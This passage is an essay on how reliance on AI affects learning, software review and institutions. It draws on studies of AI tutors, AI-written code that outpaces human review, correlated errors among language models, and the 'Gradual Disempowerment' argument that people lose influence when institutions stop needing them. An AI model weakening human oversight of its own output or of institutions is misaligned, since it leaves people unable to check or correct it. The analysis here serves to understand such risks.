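Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms built two of the four weekly mathematics lessons around Gemini. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product,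 although it paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

Stronger pupils gained more. If the relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than pupils in ordinary remedial lessons, roughly what earlier research would predict for the website without a tutor. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of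 reasoning.

AI can also do harm. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, cite earlier studies in which students given generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools performed worse. To find out whether instructors could do better, they encouraged them to design AI tools for their own classes, such as role-playing exercises and tutors that ask questions. In exams without AI, students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than expected from the comparison classes. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. That may be right, but the trial varied when classes started using their tools, and no class received a centrally designed tool for comparison.

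A more specific explanation is that students learn when the tutor makes them do the thinking. In Sierra Leone, about three quarters of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and only 2 per cent gave a direct solution. Oreopoulos and Low also describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI help with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils. Those with AI worked more slowly but needed fewer attempts to reach a right answer after a mistake. A week later, pupils who had AI help and also had to master each exercise before moving on showed the most promising results, though even their gain was only marginally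 significant.

Schools may not need to restrict every student's access to AI tutors. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. They gave the students either a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or a tutor they could use at any time. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students with unrestricted access outperformed those with restricted access by 0.21 standard deviations. Students who want to understand the material may use a tutor well without restrictions, though those who only want to finish their homework may need them.

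Tutoring programs that taught pupils something relieved the teacher of explaining the same step thirty times, but left the pupils most of the work. A chatbot that just gives the answer relieves pupils of more work but also gives them less practice, which is awkward for Gehlen's idea of relief.

### More code and fewer readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test of whether relief frees people for higher tasks. It studied 802 developers at a software company whose technical head told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The technical head measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them.

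Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled. The developers used some of their new capacity for more ambitious work, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than total output. They were active about one more day a month instead of working less, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Managers who had written little code began to write more. Whether any of this counts as a higher task is a matter of taste, but it looks more like faster production than like the few decisive acts of thought that Whitehead compared to cavalry charges.

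Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, though reviewing would have been an obvious use for the time saved. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers filled the gap, and by the end they reviewed about 84 per cent of all changes.

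These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. Of every 100 pull requests before, people had reviewed 89. The company now produced 310 in the place of those 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them. Reviewers were handling more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody except the author had looked at still grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Since AI wrote most of that code, the author may not have read it closely either.

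The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers didn't withdraw a larger share of the changes they had accepted, or make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, and its results suggest that the decline in review is uneven. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally instead of each change. The rate fell most among the most heavily automated contributors,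 to below 30 per cent. Only about half of their changes were reviewed even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

Reviewing a colleague's change catches mistakes and also teaches a developer how that part of the program works, so the developer can repair it when the colleague is on holiday. When an AI system writes the change and another approves it, nobody learns this. The payroll program whose ten engineers had each read a portion would then become a program that nobody had read. Someone could still read it, unlike a neural network, but perhaps not in time to make an urgent repair the night before payday.

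### When many institutions rely on the same model

Luhmann described a similar weakness in society as a whole. In *Ecological Communication* (1986), he argued that modern function systems can't stand in for one another. If the courts stop working, hospitals can't decide who owns a house, and money can't make a false theory true. Older societies had more redundancy, or more than one way to get the same thing done. A farming family could eat what it grew if the market failed, and it also looked after its sick and taught its children. Specialised systems do each job far better but lack this redundancy.

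Modern societies make up for this by keeping spare capacity inside each system. A patient can ask a second doctor, a loser in court can appeal, and a borrower can try another bank. This works only if the second doctor might notice what the first one overlooked. If both rely on the same AI model, the second doctor is more likely to miss the same things, so the second opinion adds less.

Suppose a hospital's AI system checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, and the pharmacy's system checks them again. Each misses 5 per cent of the dangerous combinations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the two systems are the same model under different names, the second misses everything the first missed, and together they still miss 5 per cent.

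Different models might share only some faults. Suppose that out of 10,000 dangerous prescriptions, 200 involve a drug so new that every model misses it. Each model also misses 300 of the other 9,800, independently of the other models. The table gives the average number of dangerous prescriptions that would get through.

| Number of checks | Independent mistakes | Some shared faults | The same model each time |
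|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Two | 25 | 209 | 500 |
| Three | About 1 | 200 | 500 |

These invented numbers illustrate why adding checkers can achieve so little. When the checkers share some faults, the third catches only nine more prescriptions, and a tenth would catch almost none. A pharmacist who had read about the new drug that morning would help more than all of them.

Different language models share faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. For a question with three wrong options, chance would produce a match about a third of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so buying from two suppliers protects against errors less than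 one would hope.

Sharing a model has advantages too. If one excellent model misses only 0.2 per cent of dangerous prescriptions, using it everywhere is safer than combining two independent ones that each miss 5 per cent. Its supplier can also correct a known mistake once for all its customers. But every hospital would miss the same dangerous prescriptions, and if courts and banks bought from the same supplier, a failed update could stop them and the hospitals on the same morning. Sharing a supplier would recreate a dependence between systems that otherwise run separately.

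### Institutions that no longer need people

All these losses come from AI that fails, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that arises when AI works. They argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Any of these people can refuse, so a president who wants the army to fire on a crowd has to consider that the soldiers might not obey.

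If AI can do most people's work more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once AI has replaced most workers, strikes and refusals lose their force, and institutions have less reason to care what people need. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may not be able to use one institution to correct another. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it, while AI-written media shape what voters want. On this account, people could permanently lose their influence without anyone intending it and without any AI system disobeying an order or seizing power.

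The codes Luhmann ascribed to the economy and the law don't reflect whether people are doing well. Gehlen had observed that an institution can outlive its original purpose. Together, these ideas imply that an economy could keep growing after it has stopped supplying most people with anything they want.

Critics can reply that institutions already look after many people they don't need. Governments pay pensions to retired people, for example, because they vote and the law entitles them to the money. But pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and most of those workers expect to grow old. No country has found out whether votes and legal rights would protect a population if hardly anyone's work mattered.

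Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. A government that lives on oil revenue needs few taxes from its citizens, and many such governments take little notice of them. Norway was already a firm democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is. Good institutions can evidently survive the loss of one reason for having them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its dependence on them has fallen far less than Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

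A stronger reply is that people will have AI too. A tenant with a capable assistant could read the city's budget, find the clause that raised her rent and organise her neighbours, all in the same day. If assistants faithfully serve the people who use them, ordinary citizens might gain influence over institutions that only experts can follow today. This reply holds only if the tenant's assistant is about as good as the landlord's and its supplier doesn't favour the landlord. Even then, the competitive pressure to hand tasks over would remain, because someone who lets an assistant act without asking will often get ahead of someone who stops to check.

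Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that one protection will weaken. Their argument that the others will fail too is much more speculative. A fall in the share of national income that goes to wages would be a useful early sign, as would governments no longer changing course when most voters object.

### Which dependence can people reverse?

People could put up with most of these losses if they could undo them in time. A dependence is reversible if people can return to another way of doing the task before a failure does too much harm. The time available varies widely. A hospital could manage if its endoscopists needed two months to regain their skill at spotting abnormalities, since patients can wait or go elsewhere, but Bainbridge's operator may have ten minutes to take over.

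A dependence is much harder to reverse once nobody is left to teach the skill. Suppose a hospital group has 20 endoscopists who learned without AI, and each year two of them retire and are replaced by newcomers who have only ever worked with it. After five years half the doctors could still work without it, and after ten years none could. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a trainee needs about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate standard. A hospital can arrange that much practice only while it still has someone to supervise it.

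Detection rates on days with AI wouldn't reveal this decline, because they could stay high throughout. The hospital would have to switch the software off from time to time, as the Norwegian researchers did, and record how the doctors performed in the first week and how long any loss lasted. It should report newcomers separately, since an average that includes experienced doctors could stay high until those doctors left. The dependence would be reversible if the newcomers caught up after a few weeks of practice, but not if they were still missing adenomas after a year of good teaching or if nobody could teach them.

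A bank can test its dependence on a supplier in the same way, by running for a week with a different model or with clerks alone. The software company could ask two developers to repair a fault in AI-written code without using AI. These exercises cost money and, like fire drills, will seem pointless in most years.

For public institutions, losing power may be a bigger problem than losing skill. A city council that votes to end AI assessment of benefit claims and bring back caseworkers might find that the records exist only in the supplier's format, that the former caseworkers have moved to other jobs, and that it has already spent the savings. It could solve these problems with a few years and enough money, but not if a supplier or a ministry were able to ignore the vote. A council that wants to know whether its dependence is reversible should therefore try reversing a small part of it while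 its decisions are still binding.
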